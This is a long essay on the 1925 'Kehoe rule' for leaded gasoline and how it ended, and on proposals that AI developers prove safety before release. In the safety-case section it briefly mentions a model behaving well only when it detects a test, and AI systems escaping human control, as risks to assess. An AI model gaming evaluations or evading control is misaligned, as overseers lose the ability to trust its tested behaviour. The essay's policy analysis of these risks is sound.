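# The Kehoe paradigm in leaded gasoline and the burden of proof for AI

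## The 1925 decision to keep leaded gasoline on sale

The Kehoe paradigm is the rule that a product stays in use until its critics prove that it does actual harm. It is named after Robert Kehoe, an American physician and toxicologist who worked for the makers of leaded gasoline. Kehoe stated the rule in Washington on 20 May 1925, at a conference the Surgeon General had called to find out whether lead in gasoline endangered the public. American policy on lead followed his rule for about forty years. Some current proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would reverse it by requiring companies that train the most capable models to show safety before they go ahead.

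### The additive and its makers

Tetraethyl lead (TEL) is a liquid lead compound that dissolves in gasoline and stops engines from knocking. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), explained knocking to the conference (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). An engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses the mixture with a piston and ignites it with a spark. The smaller the space left above the piston, the more work the engine gets out of the fuel. But if an engine compressed ordinary gasoline too much, the mixture burned sixty or seventy times too fast at full load, such as on a hill, and its heat went into the cylinder walls instead of driving the piston. This made a knocking sound and could damage the motor.

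Kettering's staff had tried iodine, which worked at 3 percent of the fuel, and aniline, which worked at 2 percent, but nobody could supply enough of either. TEL worked at about one part in 1,300. Kettering said that engineers could now build motors at least 50 percent more efficient. Motorists would get that gain only once carmakers redesigned their engines to suit the fuel.

A GM laboratory under Thomas Midgley discovered leaded gasoline in December 1921, and a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, first sold it to the public in February 1923. By May 1925 drivers had bought about 300 million gallons under the trade name "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead".

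Accounts differ on who founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold tetraethyl lead (TEL), the additive in leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, name DuPont and GM. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, says GM and DuPont formed it with Standard Oil of New Jersey as a joint venture in August 1924. The owners were probably GM and Standard alone, since Kovarik names only those two as selling their interest in 1962. DuPont manufactured TEL for Ethyl and owned part of GM, which probably explains the confusion.

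By 1925, people had long known that lead was poisonous. Roman writers had described what its fumes did to workers, and Alice Hamilton, the physician who became Harvard's first woman professor, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois industry. Lead accumulates in the bones, so small daily doses add up. TEL also enters through the skin as well as the lungs, and its early symptoms do not resemble those of ordinary lead poisoning. But nobody knew whether the lead in car exhaust would harm people who did not work with lead.

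Scientists had raised that question before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922, Rosner and Markowitz recount, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. One official there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about health effects, Midgley replied that the matter had received serious thought but that "no actual experimental data" existed. GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under a contract that eventually let Ethyl approve any paper before publication.

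### Bayway

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the unit making TEL at Standard Oil's Bayway works, near Elizabeth, New Jersey, died. Another 35 suffered severe tremors, palsies and hallucinations. These figures come from Rosner and Markowitz; Kovarik gives seven deaths in his summary but five in his narrative. Some of the men snatched at insects that were not there, and others had to be put in straitjackets. A plant supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard."

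Midgley blamed careless workers. At a press conference he washed his hands in TEL and said he would take no risk in doing so every day, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel anyway. Rosner and Markowitz say New York State did too, but its health commissioner told the 1925 conference that the state had banned only the concentrated fluid and still allowed treated gasoline, with restrictions.

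Bayway showed that concentrated TEL could kill within days, but not whether exhaust from gasoline containing one part TEL in 1,300 was dangerous. The industry's most prominent critic, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on gas poisoning, at first missed this distinction. He warned that a car in trouble on Fifth Avenue could drive passers-by mad. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, a history of the press coverage, he had assumed that the public would be exposed to the compound at full strength. He made a much better argument in a speech of 21 April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public or the government noticed.

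### The conference of 20 May 1925

Ethyl had already suspended sales when the conference met. Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of the meeting, but the company's sales manager told the conference that the date was 5 May. The attendees were therefore discussing whether a product already off the market should return.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who chaired the meeting, began by saying that no federal law let his service act against TEL even if it proved harmful. Henderson replied that if gasoline were a food, the government would have full authority over it, and he asked for legislation to close the gap.

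The evidence was thin, and most of it came from the companies or from work they had paid for. R. R. Sayers of the Bureau of Mines reported that animals had breathed exhaust from treated gasoline 188 times over about eight months without storing lead. In a second run, with five times the usual dose of TEL, some animals stored lead, and after six months the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5 percent lead. Kehoe had examined 30 men who drove, fueled or repaired cars in Dayton, most of them for two years or more, and found no poisoning. He also found lead in the excreta of ten of these men and of ten men he had chosen for comparison because they had no known contact with lead.

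David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, set Kehoe's study aside because he thought that finding lead in so many of the comparison group meant something had gone wrong. Howard Haggard of Yale suggested that leaded gasoline had contaminated everyone. This was a weak reply, since Kehoe had chosen his comparison group in Columbus, Ohio, because nobody sold the fuel there. Kehoe told the meeting that he did not consider his data conclusive.

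Kehoe was 31. He had taken his medical degree at the University of Cincinnati in 1920 and taught physiology there. Nriagu (1998) writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Kettering hired him for GM in May 1924 to look into the hazards at the TEL plants. Kehoe testified that he started work "early in June", so he may have been hired in May and started the next month. The list of delegates gave his medical college as his affiliation, although he also sat for GM on the three-company committee that oversaw the research on TEL. He later became medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at Cincinnati. The lead industry built that laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university.

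Kehoe made his pledge in answer to Henderson, who had complained that industry treated poisoning as a minor consequence of progress. Kehoe said the companies cared about facts, and that if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists" in handling the gasoline or in its exhaust, or an actual danger to the public, distribution would stop "from that moment". But he said nobody should throw such a useful material "into the discard on the basis of opinions." Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who called TEL an "apparent gift of God", made the same demand more bluntly, saying that only "proofs of the fact", and not fears, could justify stopping its development.

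The industry had offered to stop selling leaded gasoline if someone showed conclusively that it was a hazard. M. DeM. Touart, medical director of the Reconstruction Hospital in New York, proposed the reverse. He said the gasoline was "under suspicion" and the public should not get it until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. He had seen 49 suspected victims of TEL and judged that 39 showed signs of poisoning. Some patients who seemed well had lead in their stools, which made him think that others might have been poisoned without anyone noticing. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that cars would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year if all American gasoline contained TEL. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, and because of that uncertainty he also wanted proof of safety first.

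Henderson wrote much the same in a private letter to Sayers, which Rosner and Markowitz quote. He said the authorities had so far prohibited a substance only after it had killed a number of people. He hoped that in future nobody could introduce a substance like TEL for general use "until it is proved harmless."

Hamilton objected that people outside the factory would be handling the lead. A manufacturer can ventilate a factory, examine the staff and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. Edsall compared garages with house painting, where workers were scattered and warnings about lead had largely failed. Even inside the Dayton plant, where Kehoe was monitoring the men, 18 of the about 100 who had worked there since August 1924 had shown symptoms. Hamilton asked the chemists to look for another additive, and noted that Britain,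 even during a war, had replaced a poisonous aircraft varnish after 12 deaths.

Industry speakers presented TEL as the only practical choice. Kovarik shows from company papers that GM and Standard knew of others, including alcohol and benzene. Howard himself told the meeting that 70 percent of the motor gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923 was a benzene blend. These alternatives had to be used in far larger volumes than TEL, and benzene is also a poison, so the companies had a case for preferring TEL on cost and convenience, but not for claiming that there were no alternatives.

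Most of the public health officials present still thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof of danger, as Rosner and Markowitz read the record. Henry Vaughan, who ran Detroit's health department and was president of the American Public Health Association, had sent staff to interview 170 men who had handled the fluid or the gasoline for eleven months on average. Nine had been ill at some point, and only one blamed the gasoline, a claim he dropped under questioning. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department had heard from eleven cities, none with a case to report, and argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some. (Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl, which was not public knowledge.)

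Surveys like these could detect only illness that someone had recognized as lead poisoning. Henderson thought that not one good practicing physician in a thousand would recognize a mild case caused by inhaling TEL.

Not everyone who opposed a ban wanted the fuel back on sale at once. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, held that officials should not act until the findings were reasonably conclusive. But he presumed that every health officer would like the voluntary halt in sales to continue, and he wanted future chemicals that might be dangerous to be proved harmless "beyond doubt" before they went on sale.

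### The three parts of Kehoe's rule

Four terms help clarify what the speakers disagreed about. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be; "conclusive proof" is a much higher standard than "a significant risk." The *default* is whether the maker sells the product or holds it back while the question is unsettled. The *precautionary principle*, a name that came into use decades after 1925, is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Strong versions of it put the burden of proof on the product's maker.

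In these terms, Kehoe's rule has three parts. Critics carry the burden. The standard is actual harm, established as fact. The default is sale.

The burden of proof, the standard of proof, and the default while the question is open are separate choices, and people at the conference combined them differently. Edsall was willing to argue from evidence of danger, as Kehoe asked, but he applied a lower standard. A century of experience with lead dust in other trades, plus the dust on Sayers's floor, was enough for him to call the hazard real, even though its size would take long study to establish. Touart put the burden on the makers and made holding back the default, but his standard was as severe as Kehoe's. This was a weakness, because Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, and if she was right, Touart's test amounted to a permanent ban. The default can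 also change while the burden and standard stay the same. From May 1925 the companies kept the fuel off the market during the inquiry, although neither side had proved its case.

The choice of rule makes little difference when the evidence is strong, but it decides the outcome when the evidence is weak. For example, Aub's doubt about the 50,000 tons was a reason to sell leaded gasoline under Kehoe's rule and a reason to wait under Touart's.

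Kehoe also did not say who would judge whether a hazard had been "shown". Cumming had no power to stop sales, so the promise depended on the companies keeping their word. Kehoe did not apply his demand for facts to the benefits, since the fuel saving he weighed against the risk depended on engines that carmakers had yet to sell.

Alan Loeb, who wrote two articles on the episode in the 1990s, called this the "Kehoe Rule". Nriagu drew heavily on Loeb's work but chose "paradigm", reasoning that Kehoe had offered a proposition but never carefully defined how to decide such cases.

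The meeting ended with a resolution asking the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to report on the hazard at public expense, if possible by 1 January 1926. In January, the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, and Ethyl went back to selling it.

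## Why proof of harm took forty years, and how the rule ended

Under Kehoe's rule the critics had to prove harm, but the makers of TEL paid for most of the research that could have found it. The science was also inherently hard.

### Who paid for the research

Company control of the evidence began with the Bureau of Mines, the federal agency that GM paid to test exhaust on animals. Rosner and Markowitz trace three versions of the contract. The September 1923 agreement left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 GM added a clause requiring the Bureau to submit every manuscript "for comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked for "approval" as well, and the Bureau agreed, which gave a private company the power to stop a government agency from publishing. Such a veto can influence researchers even if nobody uses it, because they know the company will read their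 drafts before publication.

Despite the secrecy, GM discussed the results before the Bureau had released anything. In July 1924, GM's Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that they would show no danger from exhaust.

Emery Hayhurst, the Ohio health official who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, wrote in an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that reports to health officials around the country bore out the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline. The journal printed it unsigned, so readers could take it for the view of the profession. According to Rosner (2026), Hayhurst kept the companies informed while he was writing it. Sixty years later the journal's editors checked their archive, found that Hayhurst had sat on the editorial committee, and published something close to an apology.

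In private, Hayhurst wrote to R. R. Sayers of the Bureau of Mines that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who thought lead had no business in the human body, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. That is a defensible view about how much risk to accept, but the editorial said there was no risk.

Industry money continued to shape the field for decades. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that industry supplied virtually all the funding for lead research for the next fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman admired Kehoe's chief opponent, but Kehoe gave a similar account, telling the Senate in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population.

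Kehoe's measurements were still useful. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted against leaded gasoline in 1973, it used one of his feeding experiments. A volunteer who took in 600 micrograms of lead a day had reached 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, the level that the EPA treated as a warning. Industry funding probably did more damage by determining which questions anyone studied and who interpreted the answers than by distorting the measurements.

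### The study of 252 men

The Surgeon General appointed a committee after the 1925 conference. It had a chance to produce independent evidence, but the conference had asked for its report within about seven months. The committee examined 252 men. Seventy-seven drove cars on leaded gasoline, and 57 worked in garages or filling stations that handled it. Another 36 drivers and 21 garage workers used unleaded fuel, and the other 61 men worked in two factories with heavy lead dust.

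So the case for letting the whole country use the fuel rested largely on 134 exposed men. Suppose each man had an independent chance *p* of a recognizable illness. The chance that the group contained no cases is (1 − *p*)^134. The committee would have had a 26 percent chance of seeing nobody ill if the fuel harmed one person in 100, and an 87 percent chance if it harmed one in 1,000. Yet one in 1,000 would mean a thousand sick people in a city of a million. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case at that rate, the committee would have needed about 3,000 exposed men.

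Even these figures make the study look better than it was. They hold only if the illness would appear within the two years or so that the men had used the fuel, and if a doctor would recognize it. The committee also studied only working men, and children later turned out to be most at risk.

The committee members understood much of this. They warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and they urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The public follow-up never happened. Kehoe argued that industry, not the public, should pay for further studies because the committee had found no immediate danger, even though its study was too small to find most kinds of harm. Nriagu notes that the press widely reported the committee's cautious finding as a clean bill of health.

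### "Normal" lead

To show that a fuel puts lead into people, a researcher has to compare them with people who have not been exposed to it. Kehoe had trouble finding such people. In his study of the TEL plant in Dayton, he compared men who handled TEL with men in the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, and he concluded that lead was "normal" in the human body.

Critics objected that Kehoe's comparison group was contaminated, so he went to a village outside Mexico City where people had little contact with cars or factories. He found lead there too, and took this as confirmation. But he had also found lead in the glazed pottery the villagers cooked in and ate from. Needleman writes that Kehoe dismissed this finding.

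This error was especially damaging because a contaminated comparison group makes any harm look smaller. If everyone carries extra lead, the exposed and "unexposed" groups differ less, and the illness lead causes in both looks like ordinary ill health.

### Safe levels

Kehoe also held that lead was harmless below certain thresholds. He put the safe concentration in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic meter, based on experiments in which volunteers breathed lead in a chamber. City air in the 1960s contained somewhat over 1 microgram, so he saw "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about the public. Later experimenters in Albany kept volunteer prisoners for 23 hours a day in air containing 10.9 micrograms, about a tenth of Kehoe's limit. The lead in the prisoners' blood almost doubled in 18 weeks, from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams.

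Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that lead poisoning in infants and young children did not begin below 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. That is about 23 times the reference value the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now uses, which is 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, a nearly equivalent unit. Kehoe's figure was for the onset of recognizable illness, while the CDC uses its value to identify children with more lead in their blood than most, so that doctors can follow them up. The CDC value is not a safe level, because no safe level has been found.

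These thresholds determined what could count as proof. Kehoe had asked critics to show an "actual hazard", and he defined lead poisoning by clinical symptoms. A child who had 50 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood and was slow to learn would not have counted as evidence of a hazard.

Alan Loeb, who named the "Kehoe Rule", argued that under it "both possible outcomes accommodated Ethyl" (quoted in Nriagu). If leaded gasoline was harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, Ethyl could keep selling it during the long time it would take to prove the harm. The argument does not depend on anyone having lied, because a company that sincerely believed in its product would have liked the rule just as much. But it assumes that Ethyl would never have to pay for the damage, since a company that expected large claims would have had a reason to find out sooner whether its product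 was harmful.

Some of the delay was nobody's fault. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the case that ended Kehoe's rule for gasoline, the D.C. Circuit listed four difficulties in proving harm. Low doses might take a lifetime to do harm, and emissions had been at their then-current level for only 15 to 20 years. Everyone breathed the lead, so there was no unexposed comparison group. People also took in lead from food and paint. Finally, researchers could not ethically give people harmful doses to get a faster answer. Well-funded independent scientists would have faced the same difficulties, but they would probably have discovered sooner that the comparison groups were contaminated, because that only required questioning whether the lead levels called "normal" really were.

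### Patterson separates "typical" from "natural"

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to measure the age of the Earth. This required precise readings of lead isotopes, but he kept finding far more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. To keep lead out of his samples, he built a laboratory with filtered air, purified his water and reagents, and made his staff wear gowns and masks. Other laboratories were contaminating their samples with lead from their own air and equipment. Patterson could now measure samples that contained very little lead, such as tuna from the deep Pacific, buried human remains from before the Iron Age, and Greenland ice that he could date layer by layer.

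In a 1965 article in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were only *typical* of the time. *Natural* levels were those people had before they began to mine and smelt lead. He estimated that the typical American body contained about 100 times the natural amount. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, so the 1 microgram found in cities was about 2,000 times as much.

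These ratios did not prove that anyone was ill. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, thought that human bodies had adapted to the extra lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short for that. His stronger point was that typical American blood levels ran from 10 to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, while clear symptoms appeared at 80 to 100. An ordinary person therefore had 100 times the natural level of lead, and a less than tenfold increase would reach the level of overt poisoning. After that, the fact that everyone had some lead in their blood was no longer a reason to think the amount was safe.

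Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, but recommended that the journal publish his article so that he could "display these faults" in public. Patterson later wrote to Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had tried to buy him out with research money. After the visit, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute declined to renew his contracts, though the timing alone does not prove that Ethyl caused this.

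The two men testified a week apart in June 1966, before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the senators that low doses of lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women. Kehoe disagreed, but when Muskie asked him whether medical opinion accepted that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe conceded that not many people would be "as certain as I am".

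Kehoe also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, despite the growth in traffic. Patterson produced figures from the National Air Sampling Network that showed it rising in the same city. Needleman suspects that Kehoe found a decline because his earlier measurements included more industrial sites. Patterson told Muskie that classical poisoning was only one end of a continuum, and that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

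Patterson's challenge, which Nriagu and Needleman both treat as the turning point, may have changed scientific opinion, but it did not settle the matter. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel, with Kehoe as a consultant and without Patterson, found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter raised the lead in people's blood. Anyone who insisted on conclusive proof of harm could still say that nobody had supplied it.

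### The law asks for less than proof

In 1925 the Surgeon General had no power to stop the sale of TEL. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 gave the new EPA power to control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The House had passed a version that required specific findings, and its sponsor said the agency could act only if it had proved the danger "by facts", but the final law dropped that requirement.

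The EPA gave the job of applying the Act to two beginners, Bridbord and Hanson. They recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the agency chose them mainly because nobody else was free. The agency read the Act as not requiring "irrefutable evidence of harm". Its first proposal, in 1972, still tried to calculate a safe level of lead in air, using an equation that predicted blood lead from air lead. Critics pointed out that the equation ignored how much lead people ate.

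The EPA then changed its argument. It said that people were getting too much lead in total, and that gasoline was the source the government could most easily cut. An environmental group obtained a court order forcing a decision within 30 days, and in November 1973 the agency issued a rule to reduce lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

Ethyl and other companies sued. Ethyl argued that the law required proof of actual harm, the standard Kehoe had announced in 1925. A three-judge panel agreed in December 1974 and struck down the rule. In 1976 the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

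Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that to endanger people means to threaten them, so the agency could act before any injury occurred. A "significant risk of harm" was enough. How probable the harm had to be depended on how bad it would be, so that a small chance of a grave harm could count as a danger, and so could a large chance of a lesser one. The agency did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", although it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". In a footnote Wright compared standards of proof. Scientists want 95 percent certainty before they call something a fact, he wrote, while an ordinary civil jury needs only 51 percent. (This is a loose account of statistical significance, but the contrast is fair.)

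Women who lived 3.7 meters from a highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women who lived 38 meters away. An experiment in which a man ate a diet containing traceable lead for 160 days found that 28 percent of the lead in his blood came from the air. But a survey of seven cities found no correlation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood, though it did find more lead in the blood of city dwellers than in that of suburban residents of the same city.

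In his dissent, Judge Malcolm Wilkey cited an EPA scientist's estimate that air lead explained only 3 percent of that gap. He also doubted the agency's theory that children swallowed lead in street dust, since toddlers do not play on busy roads. The EPA's own staff had written that none of the cited dust studies directly implicated car exhaust in harming anyone.

### Which part of the rule gave way

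Kehoe's rule had put the burden of proof on critics, required them to show actual harm, and allowed sales to continue in the meantime. Only the requirement to show actual harm clearly changed. The EPA still had to make the case against leaded gasoline, and Ethyl never had to show that it was safe. To ban an additive outright, the agency even had to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous. Leaded gasoline also stayed on sale throughout, and in 1976 it still made up about 90 percent of the market.

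The two rulings help show how much the standard of proof mattered, because the statute and the agency's evidence were the same in 1974 and 1976. The industry won before the panel, which wanted facts that led "ineluctably" to the EPA's conclusion, but lost before the full court, which accepted a significant risk. The comparison is imperfect because Wilkey thought the evidence failed even by the EPA's own standard. But the agency had admitted in 1973 that not every link in its argument about dust was beyond dispute, so it would almost certainly have lost under Kehoe's standard.

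The outcome depended not only on a lower standard but also on an agency with the power to act and an administrator willing to use it. Once the EPA had acted, the judges asked only whether its decision had a rational basis, so the companies had to show that it did not. The majority added that it "might well have sustained" a decision *not* to regulate on the same evidence.

Lead also came out of gasoline because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to use to meet new limits on other pollutants. The EPA therefore issued a separate rule to make lead-free fuel available, which took effect on 1 July 1974, according to the opinion in *Amoco Oil v. EPA* published by Justia. Engineers could test whether lead disabled a converter far more easily than doctors could test whether it harmed a child, and this rule got through the courts two years before the health rule did.

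Opponents of the health rule said that converters made it unnecessary, since leaded gasoline would disappear as old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson answer that the health rule cut emissions from old cars sooner and guarded against a new kind of engine that could meet the other emission limits while running on leaded fuel. Both points are reasonable, but nobody can say exactly how much of the decline each rule caused.

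The average American child's blood lead fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s, according to Needleman. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms fell by 98 percent between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Some of the decline came from cuts in lead from other sources, such as paint and food cans. By Kehoe's threshold of 80 micrograms, the average child of 1978 was in no danger and would not have benefited from the decline. Needleman notes that better studies have since found that lead impairs children's psychological performance at lower and lower levels.

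## Proposals that AI developers must show safety first

When the D.C. Circuit ended Kehoe's rule for gasoline in 1976, it lowered the standard of proof but left the burden on the government. Some proposals for AI would go further and put the burden on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes barring a company from developing or deploying a high-risk system until the company shows that it keeps the risks below a level the regulator has chosen.

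### How a reversed burden would work

Such a regime needs a criterion for which models to examine, so that it doesn't cover simple ones such as spam filters. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this before training starts, so a government can step in before the model exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a better guide, but they can be run only after the model is trained.

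The government then decides how much risk it will accept. As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They take the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that its core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Unlike the reactor rule, their AI limits don't specify a period. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied yearly and ten developers each ran that risk, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 every year.

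To show that it meets the limit, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can test how the model behaves, including when hired attackers try to make it misbehave. It can also study the model's internal workings, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. A third kind of evidence is how the model was built, ideally with mathematical proofs of limits on what it can do. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. They also proposed that regulators examine the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

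Outside reviewers check the developer's safety case, and the regulator refuses permission if it fails. An inconclusive case also fails, because the developer has the burden of proof.

Suppose the risk limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000 per model per year, and a company wants to release a model over the compute trigger. (The other numbers here are invented.) The company argues that a disaster requires three things. Someone capable of an attack has to seek the model's help, which the company puts at 1 in 10 in a given year. That person has to get past the safeguards. And the help has to make the difference between failure and success, which the company puts at 1 in 100. To stay within the limit, the safeguards can fail at most once in 100 attempts, since 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

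The company hires testers, who make 100 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and fail every time. Safeguards that fail 3 percent of the time would still stop all 100 attempts about one time in twenty. Even if the reviewers accept the company's other two numbers, the risk could still be about 3 in 100,000, so they reject the model. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the company needs 299 attempts, all unsuccessful. It can run more tests, or offer the model only to customers it has vetted, which would make an attacker less likely to get access. Under Kehoe's rule, the company could have gone ahead after the first 100 attempts, or without any testing, because nobody had shown a hazard.

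More testing would not settle the other two numbers. If a reviewer thinks the model's help would be decisive one time in ten, the risk is ten times higher, and no experiment is likely to resolve the disagreement. Attackers also learn from one another, so a safeguard that has held for months can fail constantly once someone publishes a way around it. The regulator's decision would depend largely on whose estimates it believed.

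### From scaling policies to a ban on superintelligence

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued for reversing the burden of proof in their recommendations for the AI Safety Summit in Britain. They mainly criticized responsible scaling policies, voluntary plans under which a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards as it finds them. In *Taking control*, the current text of those recommendations, Miotti (2025) objects that such plans presume AI is safe until auditors show otherwise, the opposite of normal practice in high-risk industries. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the dangerous model already exists. Miotti thinks waiting for such a test result is self-defeating when the harm could be human extinction.

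Miotti would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere except in one international laboratory, and would require evidence of safety for large runs below that cap. California's current law starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher, so Miotti's cap would rule out today's frontier models.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, promised a pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, so the complaint that such policies contain no concrete commitments was too strong at the time. But the promise was voluntary, and the company could withdraw it. Kehoe's pledge to stop distribution had the same weakness. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticized Anthropic for abandoning, in the third version of its policy, the commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,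 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

In 2024 several papers adapted the safety case to AI. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three coauthors, described four arguments a developer could make. It could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to argue, but it stops being true as models improve.

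Supporters of safety cases also argued that putting the burden of proof on developers was practical because developers can get the information most easily. The developer has the unreleased model and the training records, and it employs the people who understand them. A regulator would have to ask for all of this. This is a good argument for making developers produce the evidence, but not for letting them judge it, since a company that holds all the evidence can also choose what to show.

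In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for "intolerable" risk. Governments and companies would agree on them in advance and leave a margin of safety, so that a developer would have to stop before its model reached the dangerous level.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much stricter. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to ban the development of AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". No single company could meet these conditions by filing a safety case. A determined minority of scientists could also keep a consensus from forming, which makes the demand similar to Touart's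 in 1925 for conclusive proof that leaded gasoline was not poisonous. The signatories could reply that a technology this powerful should have to pass a severe test. Their second condition goes beyond safety, because it would let the public refuse a system that every expert thought was safe.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main American or European rules requires a frontier developer to prove to a government that its model is safe before releasing it.

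| Rule | Who has to show what | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes a safety plan and reports on new models | The developer's own | Release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer assesses and reduces serious risks | Largely the developer's own, but the European Commission can challenge it | Release, unless the Commission intervenes |
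| US voluntary framework | The developer can give the government early access | Unpublished | Release, at least on paper |
| US export-control action of June 2026 | The government decides that a model is a security risk | Unpublished | Withdrawal |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including for breaking its own framework. But a company that writes a weak framework and follows it could still comply with the law.

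The EU goes further. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models generally apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict or recall models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. This is close to affirmative safety, except that each company writes its own criteria and first judges for itself whether it has met them.

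Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, has talked of releasing models after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A drug maker has to submit evidence from controlled trials, under published rules, and cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security pointed out that the order creates no mandatory license, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

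On 12 June, soon after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Meanwhile, under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations that officials had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

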